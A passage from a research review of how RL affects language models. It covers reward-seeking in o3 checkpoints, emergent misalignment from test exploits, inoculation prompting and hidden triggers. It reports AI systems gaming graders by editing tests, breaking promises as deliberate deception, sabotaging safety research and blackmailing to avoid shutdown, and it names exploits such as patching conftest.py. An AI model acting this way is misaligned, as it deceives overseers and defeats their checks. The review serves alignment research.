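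Some RL methods already train a related skill, correcting oneself without help. Jiang and colleagues cite one example, *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, by Kumar and colleagues (2024). Another example is Satori-7B, a model trained to decide when to reflect on earlier steps. In tests by Jang and colleagues, its overall accuracy on the MATH500 variants was 37.3%, compared with 38.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, so learning to reflect evidently did not make it better at respecting unusual conditions.

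*Behavior Cue Reasoning* (2026) requires a model to state a provisional answer and then continue reasoning. It reports that prompting and RL both failed to teach this because models fixated on any answer already in their reasoning. SFT worked, although training for too long damaged the model's other abilities. We would expect RL to fail if the starting model almost never moved on from a stated answer, because RL would have almost nothing to reinforce.

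*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that 89% of failures on a selected set of mathematics problems involved a thinking trap. Its method trains a separate controller to predict where the reasoning went wrong, deletes everything from that point and restarts the model from the text before it, so the model does not have to overrule itself. In severe cases, the method also makes the new attempt more random. This improved results on mathematics and science benchmarks without changing the model's weights.

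## Reward hints preferred to instructions in o3's training run

A model may override an instruction because it expects something else to earn a higher score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. High scores alone don't meet this definition, because a model can learn to write "goblin" when the word raises its reward without representing a grader.

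Reward-seeking is hard to detect because graders usually reward what developers want, so a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves just like one that tries to satisfy the developer. The difference appears only when the model believes that the grader rewards something other than what the user or developer wants. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research set up such conflicts for checkpoints of o3 and found that, as RL went on, the model more often chose what it believed the grader would reward.

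The checkpoints come from the same stretch of RL in which o3 developed its new jargon, before any safety training. Comparing them avoids the differences in size, data and SFT that usually separate finished models. However, a later checkpoint is more capable and may reason for longer, and either could affect how it responds to a test.

### A request for one number and a reward for another

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes the simplest test. The user asks for an even number, but a data field in the prompt contains a hint that an odd number earns a reward. The researchers call the share of odd answers the gaming rate. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of work by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), gives an example with the numbers reversed. The user asks for a random odd number, a stray-looking block of metadata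 mentions a grader that rewards even ones, and a late checkpoint answers 4.

The researchers built the test after noticing that the model mentioned evaluations more often as RL continued. They first thought it was trying to work out whether a scenario was real or a test of alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions). But the model often identified alignment tests correctly and then chose the misaligned action. In almost every environment, it seemed to be reasoning about the grader or the reward. Asking for a number removes the question of whether the scenario is real and lets the researchers change one sentence at a time.

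Late in RL, the model favoured the hint over the instruction more strongly than it had earlier. The gaming rate varied greatly with the wording of the instruction, but it was consistently higher for the late checkpoint than for the early checkpoint or the released o3, which had also undergone safety training.

A model might treat a conspicuous hint in a short prompt as part of a puzzle and use it regardless of its meaning. To test this, the researchers renamed the field. The model did not follow the hint when the field was called "cost" or "loss", but followed it increasingly over training when the field was called "score" or "grade". It was therefore responding to the field's meaning and not just copying its value. This does not completely rule out the puzzle explanation, because if odd numbers incur a loss, the field and the user's instruction both point to an even number and do not conflict.

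The late checkpoint also followed hints that were hard to read. In one version, the researchers wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language made up of eight punctuation marks. The model decoded the program in its reasoning text without running it and followed the hint.

The researchers also tried increasingly explicit instructions, which told the model that the prompt was a test for reward hacking, that following the hint would be misaligned, and that they did not want it to do so. This reduced the behaviour, but the late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint. The behaviour also persisted when they warned the model that people would review violations.

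The behaviour therefore meets the first section's test for persistence against prompting, at least in this artificial task. But the model's reasoning repeatedly went through nearly every plausible interpretation of the prompt, so it may not have treated the sentence stating what the researchers want as reliable. The researchers therefore treat the test as a measure of which interpretation the model favours and how that changes during training.

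### Reasoning about graders during the run

OpenAI's study of the same run, discussed earlier for its findings on o3's odd vocabulary, covers this kind of reasoning more broadly under the term "metagaming". The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight that is not part of the scenario. It can do this without deciding whether it is in training or in use, and its beliefs about the grader can be wrong.

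During the run, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. Such remarks stayed at zero in ability tests, but metagaming in general increased in both kinds of test. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because in a scenario that pressured the model to falsify records, metagaming rose steadily while its reasoning length stayed about the same.

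However, incentives affected whether the model mentioned evaluation more often as the run progressed. Mentions increased in a scenario where the model learns that scoring above a threshold on a set of questions will block its deployment, but not in one where scoring below the threshold blocks deployment.

A model can metagame without seeking reward, since it may reason about the grader's preferences and then ignore them. In another scenario, the model reasoned more and more about reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. Successful reward hacking also stayed very rare in the training tasks.

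Counting mentions of graders can miss a change in behaviour. Højmark and colleagues found little difference between the early and late checkpoints in scenarios designed to reveal reward-seeking. Both reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Because the actions were more common than the reasoning, the model must have acted for the grader in some transcripts without mentioning it.

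Højmark and colleagues cite a related finding from Anthropic that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

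### Training two copies to hold opposite beliefs

A more direct test is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes. Suppose a model comes to believe that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) to ordinary loops. If it then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to satisfy the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions, since graders presumably reward what users like.

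Højmark and colleagues encountered this problem in their first experiments. They taught a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership that EU law preferred comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and wrote comprehensions. Their solution, contrastive synthetic document fine-tuning, therefore gives two parties opposite preferences:

1. The researchers describe an imaginary world in which the grader prefers comprehensions and another party, such as users, prefers loops.
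2. A language model turns the description into about 9,200 documents, half about each party, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
3. One copy of the model trains on these documents by predicting their text, as in pretraining.
4. A second copy trains on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
5. Both copies do the same programming tasks, with no mention of the documents.

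The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers loops

If the first copy writes comprehensions in 70% of its answers and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap means that the model follows the other party.

The documents describe what each party prefers but never show a model acting on those preferences, because the copies might simply imitate it. The researchers set the grader's preferences against those of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The law served as a control because it should matter little to a model writing code. The researchers also tested two other style choices: whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to handle errors or let the program fail. None of the three choices has a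 correct answer, so the model has little reason to prefer one option except to please somebody.

### Why the beliefs are not in the prompt

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would take far fewer resources, but Højmark and colleagues give two reasons against it. First, the claims are false and often absurd, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on loops, so a model that read them in a prompt would probably not believe them. Second, a capable model might recognise the conflict as a test and give the answer it thinks the testers want. In one of their examples, the model reasons that it should side with users because graders will reward that, and its answer then looks like loyalty to users.

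They tried the prompt method anyway, and it reliably detected preferences they had planted with explicit instructions. It also showed that both the early and late o3 checkpoints favoured the grader. However, this preference did not grow from the early checkpoint to the late one, and in many comparisons it shrank. The researchers mainly attribute this to the model's growing tendency to reason about the test. They also note that the late checkpoint was generally less responsive to instructions on IFEval, which adds to the mixed evidence on RL and instruction following.

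The researchers' case against the prompt method is partly circular. They consider it unreliable because it did not show the increase they expected and found with their own method. Clear cases of a model recognising the test and then answering against the grader were rare. The increase may depend partly on how the researchers change the model's beliefs.

### The trend over 14 programming evaluations

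The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from the o3 run. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairings of the four parties and two directions. Ten of the 14 evaluations place a programming task inside a dilemma, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the researchers measured only the style of the code.

The average gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints against all three opponents. Pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to any preference in the documents. The table gives the estimated probability that each gap grew, first for the average over all evaluations and then as a count of individual evaluations.

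| Pairing | Probability that the average gap grew | Evaluations with a probability above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Grader and users | 1.000 | 9 of 14 |
| Grader and OpenAI's leadership | 1.000 | 7 of 14 |
| Grader and EU law | 1.000 | 11 of 14 |
| Users and OpenAI's leadership | 0.623 | 0 of 14 |
| Users and EU law | 0.980 | 3 of 14 |
| OpenAI's leadership and EU law | 0.835 | 3 of 14 |

These probabilities overstate the certainty of the results because they account for the limited number of answers from each copy but not for differences between training runs. The researchers trained only one copy per setting, so they couldn't measure those differences. When they trained a smaller model five times in one setting, using an earlier version of the method, the results spanned 4 to 6 percentage points. Any two of those runs shared over 80% of their documents, so fully independent runs would probably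 vary more. Even so, noise alone is unlikely to explain so many increases that involve the grader.

The trend was clear on short Python problems but uncertain on longer exercises in which the model worked as an agent. On a set of ethical dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users more likely shrank than grew.

Better recall of the documents could explain part of the increase. The late checkpoint mentioned their contents more often in its reasoning, and these mentions were almost always of the grader's preference. In the ten dilemma tasks, the share of responses with such mentions rose from about 1% to 11% among the fifth with the longest reasoning. However, all four checkpoints recalled the preferences about equally well when asked directly. The increase also remained when the researchers counted only responses that recalled the preferences correctly, although this left at most 1.1% of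 the early checkpoint's responses in the dilemma tasks.

Programming may also make the model think of graders more readily than of company leaders or EU law. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing this by setting the grader against PEP 8, Python's official style guide, but they have not done so. The results show that the grader's preferences gained influence over the model's code, but the reason is less certain.

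### Promises that depend on the grader

A preference for quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment, this time testing honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. In the main test, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish a programming task, but a supervisor grants the necessary permissions only if the model promises never to use that tool.

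| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the early checkpoint believed that the grader rewards finishing, its odds of breaking its promise roughly doubled. The same belief multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by more than 60. A second test, in which the model can falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern, with a small gap early in RL and a large one later.

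In a transcript the researchers chose as an example, the late checkpoint notes that the leadership considers any broken commitment a failure. It then reasons that its responses are usually graded on whether the tests pass, calls its plan "explicit deception" and carries it out.

Training on either set of documents brought the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises well below its previous level, probably because both sets made honesty more prominent. The late checkpoint, which usually broke its promises, stayed near its original rate when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. It mostly stopped breaking them when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though its documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished at all costs. The experiment therefore does not show that a belief about the grader can make an honest model dishonest.

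### Checks on models with a known tendency

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues used SFT to train three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points on comprehensions, in the grader's favour.

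On the three other evaluations, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version rather than to the method, because the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its role least well. Their explanation is plausible, but the check is a weaker test of the method if its failures can be partly attributed to the trained version.

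A stronger check used two models that Redwood Research had separately trained with RLVR on programming tasks. Both models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, learned to pass by editing the test files. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in Redwood's version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b learned the lesson more strongly, which fits the larger rise. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than test editing. Kimi's figures are harder to interpret because its documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, although Kimi is not an OpenAI model.

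These before-and-after comparisons are useful because the training had a known flaw that rewarded cheating. Cheating can evidently increase reward-seeking, but successful reward hacking stayed rare in o3's run, so the same flaw may not explain the trend there.

Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b also behaved in a way that resembles the tool invention described earlier. After training it on documents about users' preferences alone, the researchers asked it in an ordinary chat what users preferred. In 23 of 96 responses it gave no answer, because it treated the question as something to look up in a repository, on the web or in hidden messages, though the chat offered no way to do so.

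### Limits of the o3 results and the Olmo 3 replication

The o3 results are from checkpoints without safety training, so they do not show how the released model behaves. They also come from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks, so they provide little evidence of how a model behaves on long projects with less supervision.

A model trained to hold a belief can still suspect that it is being tested. In the transcript about the broken promise, the late checkpoint considers whether the scenario is testing the leadership's rule on honesty, then decides it is not. It would be a more serious problem for the method if a model doubted the belief itself. The researchers searched about 80,000 responses for such doubts and found only one, in which a Redwood model wondered whether the information about the grader was a red herring. The search offers only limited reassurance, because a model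 might have doubts without writing them down.

The result has also not yet been replicated on an open model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a project for the AI safety course ARENA 9.0, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the experiment on Olmo 3, using public checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and found no effect. vigji has published the code, documents and test outputs, so other researchers can check this finding, which they cannot do for results from o3's unreleased checkpoints.

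This is evidence against the idea that RLVR always produces reward-seeking, but it does not contradict the o3 results. Olmo 3's post-training was short, and OpenAI may have used far more RL on o3. A less capable model may also have a less definite concept of a grader.

The method could have failed on Olmo 3. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively before they got reliable results, and they warn that finding no effect in a new model could mean either that it does not seek reward or that the setup is poor. Training Olmo 3 to exploit its tests, as Redwood did with gpt-oss-120b, would help separate these explanations. If the method still found no effect after that training, finding none after ordinary RLVR would be weak evidence that the model does not seek reward.

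### Disagreement about the motive

The definition of reward-seeking does not specify a motive. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, which researchers call a terminal motive. It might instead have an instrumental motive, seeking approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to itself during training. The distinction matters because a model with an instrumental motive would have no reason to please graders once they could no longer affect it.

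In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had studied o3's reasoning said that people often concluded the late checkpoint was pursuing only the reward for the current task, and found this less worrying. The researcher concluded that "we can't tell what it is". A standard way to find out is to test whether a model will reveal its goals honestly. But almost any question that touched on reward set off long reasoning about what the questioner wanted, which could support nearly any interpretation.

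A commenter disagreed, arguing that a model with long-term plans would ignore such an obvious hint, because following it reveals a kind of misalignment that developers can easily reduce by training. On this view, only a model that cares mainly about immediate reward would follow the hint so readily.

The researcher replied that the checkpoint had not yet had any training to appear aligned, so it had little reason to expect bad consequences from revealing misalignment. Developers are also unlikely to retrain a model extensively over something this minor. And a model with a long-term goal might have learned during RL to pursue reward without thinking about that goal each time. The researcher still doubted that this model was coherently pursuing a hidden long-term goal, because it was not capable of long tasks.

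An interest in immediate reward seems the simpler of the two explanations, but the reply shows why the toy test cannot establish it. The model may also have neither motive. During RL, a model could learn that information about scoring is the most reliable guide to what a task requires, and follow it much like an instruction. This would explain the toy test well, because the hint is in the prompt. It would explain the broken promises less well, because there the model had to recall the grader's preference from training and follow it against the stated wishes of its developer's leadership.

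OpenAI found no case in which the o3 checkpoints adopted a villainous persona, as some models do after training on harmful examples. It concluded that the model's reasoning did not directly show why it took a misaligned action.

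## Whether later training removes a trained behaviour

The released o3 followed reward hints less often than the late checkpoint from its RL run. Safety training came between the two, but the comparison does not show whether it removed the tendency or only suppressed it in situations like the ones it covered. If it was only suppressed, the behaviour would be hidden from ordinary tests, whether or not the model intended to hide it, and would return under other conditions. Two large experiments are relevant to this question. Researchers at Anthropic tried to remove an unwanted behaviour, and researchers at OpenAI tried to train good behaviour that would persist under later pressure.

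### From exploiting tests to sabotage

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) examines what else a model learns when it learns to cheat at programming. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe the procedure in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, which repeats the experiment with public models. The model first learns about several exploits, either by training on synthetic documents before RL or from hints in the prompt. RL then rewards it for passing tests in programming environments where the exploits work. One exploit ends the program with a success signal before any test runs. Another uses a conftest.py file to change how the testing software reports its results.

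Anthropic's model learned to exploit the tests and, at about the same time in training, began to misbehave in tasks unrelated to passing them. It sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour emergent misalignment. They first described it in models that praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice after being fine-tuned to write insecure code.

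MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model ordinary RLHF safety training on chat prompts. Afterwards, the model no longer showed misalignment in tests that resembled chat. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 70% of the original effect remained in some agentic tests, where the model carries out a task with tools.

A model can't sabotage a codebase in a chat about a recipe, so chat training has no sabotage to penalise. Any improvement in agentic tasks has to come indirectly, through the weights that all tasks share. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that more varied safety training worked better, which fits this explanation.

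Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models, which usually learned the exploits but did not consistently become broadly misaligned. One of their most misaligned models, a 7B Olmo, showed misaligned behaviour in an average of 12.8% of attempts across six tests. Most of that average came from one test, in which a trading assistant can frame a colleague for breaking the rules. The model did so in 65% of attempts. In two of the four models, training on the synthetic documents raised misalignment before any RL. OpenAI also found no villainous persona in o3's checkpoints, so Anthropic's figures may reflect its own models and training more than RL in general.

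### Permission to exploit the tests

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompt to request or permit the unwanted behaviour, and leaves the reward unchanged. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used it with SFT in *Inoculation Prompting*. To keep a model from learning to write code that works only on the provided test cases, they added a request for such code to the training prompts, then used the model without the request. Across four settings, the model learned less of the unwanted behaviour and kept most of the wanted skills. Prompts that elicited the behaviour more strongly before training were better at preventing the model from learning it.

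The effect can be selective. In a separate paper with the same main title, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained a model only on Spanish answers written in capitals, with an instruction to speak Spanish. Without the instruction, the trained model wrote in capitals but still answered in English.

MacDiarmid and colleagues applied inoculation to RL by telling the model that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still learned to exploit them, but the resulting broader misalignment was 75% to 90% lower when they tested the model without the prompt. Anthropic has since begun to use the method in training Claude.

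MacDiarmid and colleagues think a prompt that permits an exploit interrupts the association, learned in pretraining, between cheating and other bad behaviour. Rewarding an exploit that the prompt forbids may also strengthen a general tendency to do wrong, whereas a well-behaved assistant could use an exploit that the prompt permits.

In a discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of Wichers and colleagues' project gave a different account, in which the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training does not have to strengthen a "reward hacking persona". The counting rule for GRPO illustrates this, because training strongly reinforces a lone successful exploit in a group but reinforces nothing if the prompt leads every attempt to exploit the tests successfully.

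Mallen, a co-author of Wichers and colleagues' paper, points out that general prompts worked well in Anthropic's RL, whereas SFT needed prompts that described the misbehaviour quite specifically. This is probably because in RL the model writes its own exploits in response to the prompt, while SFT examples may come from elsewhere and contain behaviour that a general prompt would not have produced.

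Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the benefit of inoculation on Llama 3.3 70B, using 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Their inoculated models exploited the tests but were about as well aligned as models that had never learned to exploit them. Golechha and colleagues measured no benefit in the models they tested.

Jose and Stastny also asked whether a developer could inoculate a model in advance, without controlling the later training. They trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find vulnerabilities. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged in debate. After RL, however, it was more misaligned than a model trained without the documents. The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, and the five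 without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the chance of all four outscoring all five would be 1 in 126.

By contrast, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views led the RL-trained models to express those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association but do not easily override an existing one. Their result also suggests that interviews can be an unreliable test of training, because the model's stated opinions remained stable under pressure but did not predict what it would learn next.

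### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

Most tests of inoculation leave out the training prompt, so they can miss behaviour that depends on it. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) found that even a fixed, arbitrary training prompt can keep a learned trait from appearing when that prompt is absent. Rewording the prompt from one example to the next reduced this effect. Part of inoculation's apparent benefit may therefore come from tying the behaviour to the training prompt.

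Dubiński and colleagues searched for prompt cues that trigger misaligned behaviour in models that looked safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and good chat answers, then asked it general questions. Misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% in every mixture up to 90% insecure code. But when a system prompt asked for answers to general questions formatted as a Python string, which resembles the code examples, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave broadly misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

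The researchers found much less concealment when the good examples came after the insecure code. They trained GPT-4o first on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless chat examples. With the coding prompt, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without the prompt. That is roughly ten of 2,400 answers (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs). The later training removed nearly all of the measured misbehaviour, even with the coding prompt, but a little remained.

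Inoculation sometimes left a trigger that produced the unwanted behaviour more often than training without inoculation did. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on personal answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format. Asked for its name in that format, it answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. Inoculation cut this to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs. But when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", the rate rose to nearly 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back at substantial rates.

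These experiments used SFT, often on another model's answers, whereas Anthropic's model was trained with RL, learned from its own attempts and wrote out its reasoning. The last two differences seem to reduce misalignment. In an experiment with deliberately false trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt 21.6% of the time after training on another model's answers, and 11.6% after training on its own. With DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning in the training examples lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. Dubiński and colleagues did not test full RL, so their results don't show how much concealed misalignment Anthropic's method leaves.

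Inoculation also appears to do more than attach behaviour to a cue. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation lowered emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three 6.9-billion-parameter models. It worked better than placebo prompts, and some protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present during testing.

An attempt to control the cue has had mixed results. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, taught a 120B model a new token that marks contexts where unsafe behaviour is permitted. They included the token in the prompts while training the model on harmful advice, then tested the model without it. Broad misalignment was 17%, compared with 41% in a comparison model. However, prompts similar to the training prompts brought the misbehaviour back even without the token.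 The benefit also did not reliably extend to a smaller and a larger model, and ordinary inoculation worked as well or better.

A model that stops a trained behaviour may still not do what users want. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested models on false claims about greatest common divisors. Inoculation mostly suppressed agreement with the claims but rarely led the models to answer correctly.

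### Training good behaviour to persist

In OpenAI's experiment, persistence is the goal rather than the problem. For *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) described 15 wanted traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A language model turned these descriptions into difficult conversations in 12 areas, including health, law and engineering, and each conversation had criteria for grading the response. The researchers then trained two models with RL, using the same amount of computation for each. One model was trained only on OpenAI's standard data. For the other, the conversations replaced 5% of that data.

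The second model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit to users, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant. The traits also carried over between subjects. When the special 5% came only from health conversations, the model improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. Its score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

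The reward appears to be responsible, not just the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same 5% but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following, it did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests. The trait-trained model refused more often, in 2.7% of everyday chats compared with 1.5%, but it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused.

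They then added prompts before health conversations to steer both models towards good or bad behaviour. The table gives average alignment scores across five health and mental health tests.

| Steering prompt | Standard RL | RL with 5% trait data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Give bad medical guidance | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Give disallowed mental health responses | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Give careful medical guidance | 0.483 | 0.548 |

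The harmful prompts lowered the trait-trained model's score much less than the comparison model's, while the helpful prompt raised both scores by about 0.09. Jagadeesh and colleagues conclude that the model resists harmful steering but remains steerable towards good behaviour. General instruction following did not decline. However, training had already rewarded the behaviour requested in the helpful prompt. A stricter test of steerability would use a legitimate request that goes against a trait, such as writing dialogue for a fictional doctor who is confidently wrong. Developers may also want to change a trait they later judge to be a mistake.

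The harmful fine-tuning test trained models to give bad medical advice. This table shows how far their scores fell afterwards.

| Test | Model before RL | Model after trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

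Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread much less in the trait-trained model. Unlike the steering test, this test compared it with a model that had not been through RL. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the traits may have protected the model, or that a long RL run of any kind may make existing behaviour harder to change. If the second explanation is right, RL could also entrench unwanted habits. Fine-tuning the standard-RL model on the same bad advice would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

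The trait-trained model might also have become better at recognising tests. To check this, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked at the 16 tests based on real user data. The model did better on 14 of them, and the average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points, which implies a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37 tests. The gain may be smaller because real conversations leave less room for improvement, but the difference is still a reason not to treat the overall average as the benefit to ordinary users.

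### Training on reasons and training on the test

Anthropic's Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of chats without tools, so in agentic scenarios the model apparently fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. On this account, the behaviour came from pretraining and RL failed to remove it.

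Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the tests, in which the assistant always behaved well, reduced misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also explained the ethical reasons for the assistant's choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

A dataset less similar to the test did just as well with 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the largest set of test-like scenarios. In the smaller dataset, a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice, so the model never has to act on its own. This dataset also led to better results on a broader automated assessment. The quality of the responses was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate of misaligned actions was 19%.

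Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. In one experiment, this lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The advantage persisted through subsequent RL, but the RL tasks were aimed at harmlessness and so would be expected to support it. They did not test whether good behaviour survives RL that rewards cheating, and they do not claim that it would. Anthropic also did not test whether the gains from its separate work on automating alignment training survive extensive RL on other tasks.

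The best datasets in *Teaching Claude Why* came out of many attempts, some of which barely worked. Training can improve behaviour broadly, but a developer cannot assume it has done so just because the model does well on scenarios like those in the training data.

### How to tell removal from concealment

The range of situations in later training seems to matter most. Anthropic's model was still misaligned in agentic tasks after chat training. Kutasov and colleagues got faster improvement on agentic tests just by adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to chat-based RL tasks, even though the tasks never required the tools. The presence of the tools may have made it harder for the model to learn to behave well only in plain chats.

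Later training is more likely to conceal a behaviour, rather than remove it, when an obvious cue distinguishes the bad examples from the good ones. If all the bad examples contain code and all the good ones are conversations, a model can fit both by behaving differently in each context. Adding good examples that contain the same cue should make the data harder to fit this way. The reasons given in the training data and the strength of the behaviour's existing associations also matter, but fewer experiments support this.

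A test has to compare the model before and after the later training, along with a control model that never learned the behaviour. All three should face situations like those in the later training, situations like those where the behaviour arose, and new ones. For each group, the share of the behaviour that remains is

(rate after − control rate) / (rate before − control rate)

Suppose sabotage occurs in 42% of agentic tasks before the later training, 30% after it and 2% in the control. The control is necessary because any model can give bad answers to a strange prompt. Subtracting the control rate from the other two gives 28/40, so the remaining share is 70%. If the share in chats is zero, the training has concealed the behaviour more than removed it. A share near zero in all three groups would be good evidence of removal.

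By this standard, the test of DPO against invented tools was incomplete because its requests were much like those in the training pairs. OpenAI has published no comparable test of its remedies for the goblin behaviour. A further check would be to fine-tune the corrected model and the control on a few examples of the old behaviour. If the corrected model relearned it much faster than the control, some of what produced it had probably survived in the weights.

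No set of prompts can rule out every trigger, and Dubiński and colleagues doubt that a developer who does not know what the bad training data contained would guess the right cues. Developers can also examine a model's activations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 0% on existing tests of misalignment. The auditors altered the model's activations to make it less aware of being tested, then checked whether it still behaved well. Its good results were particularly suspect because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios similar to its blackmail tests. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 rarely blackmailed anyone but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it had trained on.

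## Tracing a behaviour to its training cause and predicting its growth

If developers knew which examples or rewards had produced a behaviour, they would no longer have to guess which cues might bring it back. Some researchers start with a finished model, search it for odd behaviours and look for their source in the training data. Others try to calculate which behaviours RL will make more common. The first approach has convincingly traced several habits, but mostly to SFT data. The second is newer and deals directly with RL.

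### Searching for odd behaviour with SURF

Developers assemble post-training data from many separate datasets, each meant to teach one kind of behaviour. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that models also learn accidental patterns from these datasets. For example, if the prompts in a coding dataset happen to use formal language, a model may learn to respond to formal language with code.

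The resulting answers can be strange. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. When a parent wrote about accidentally locking their son in his room, Claude Opus 4.5 mistook the message for a riddle and answered that the son was a donkey.

Murray and colleagues built a program called SURF to find such cases. It needs only a written description of the failure (a rubric) and access to the model's answers, so it works on commercial models. Each round has five steps:

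1. SURF draws up to five features from a long list, such as "The query is in Russian".
2. A language model writes a prompt that has all of these features.
3. The model under test answers the prompt.
4. A judge model scores the answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric.
5. SURF keeps the prompts with the highest scores and makes their features more likely in the next round.

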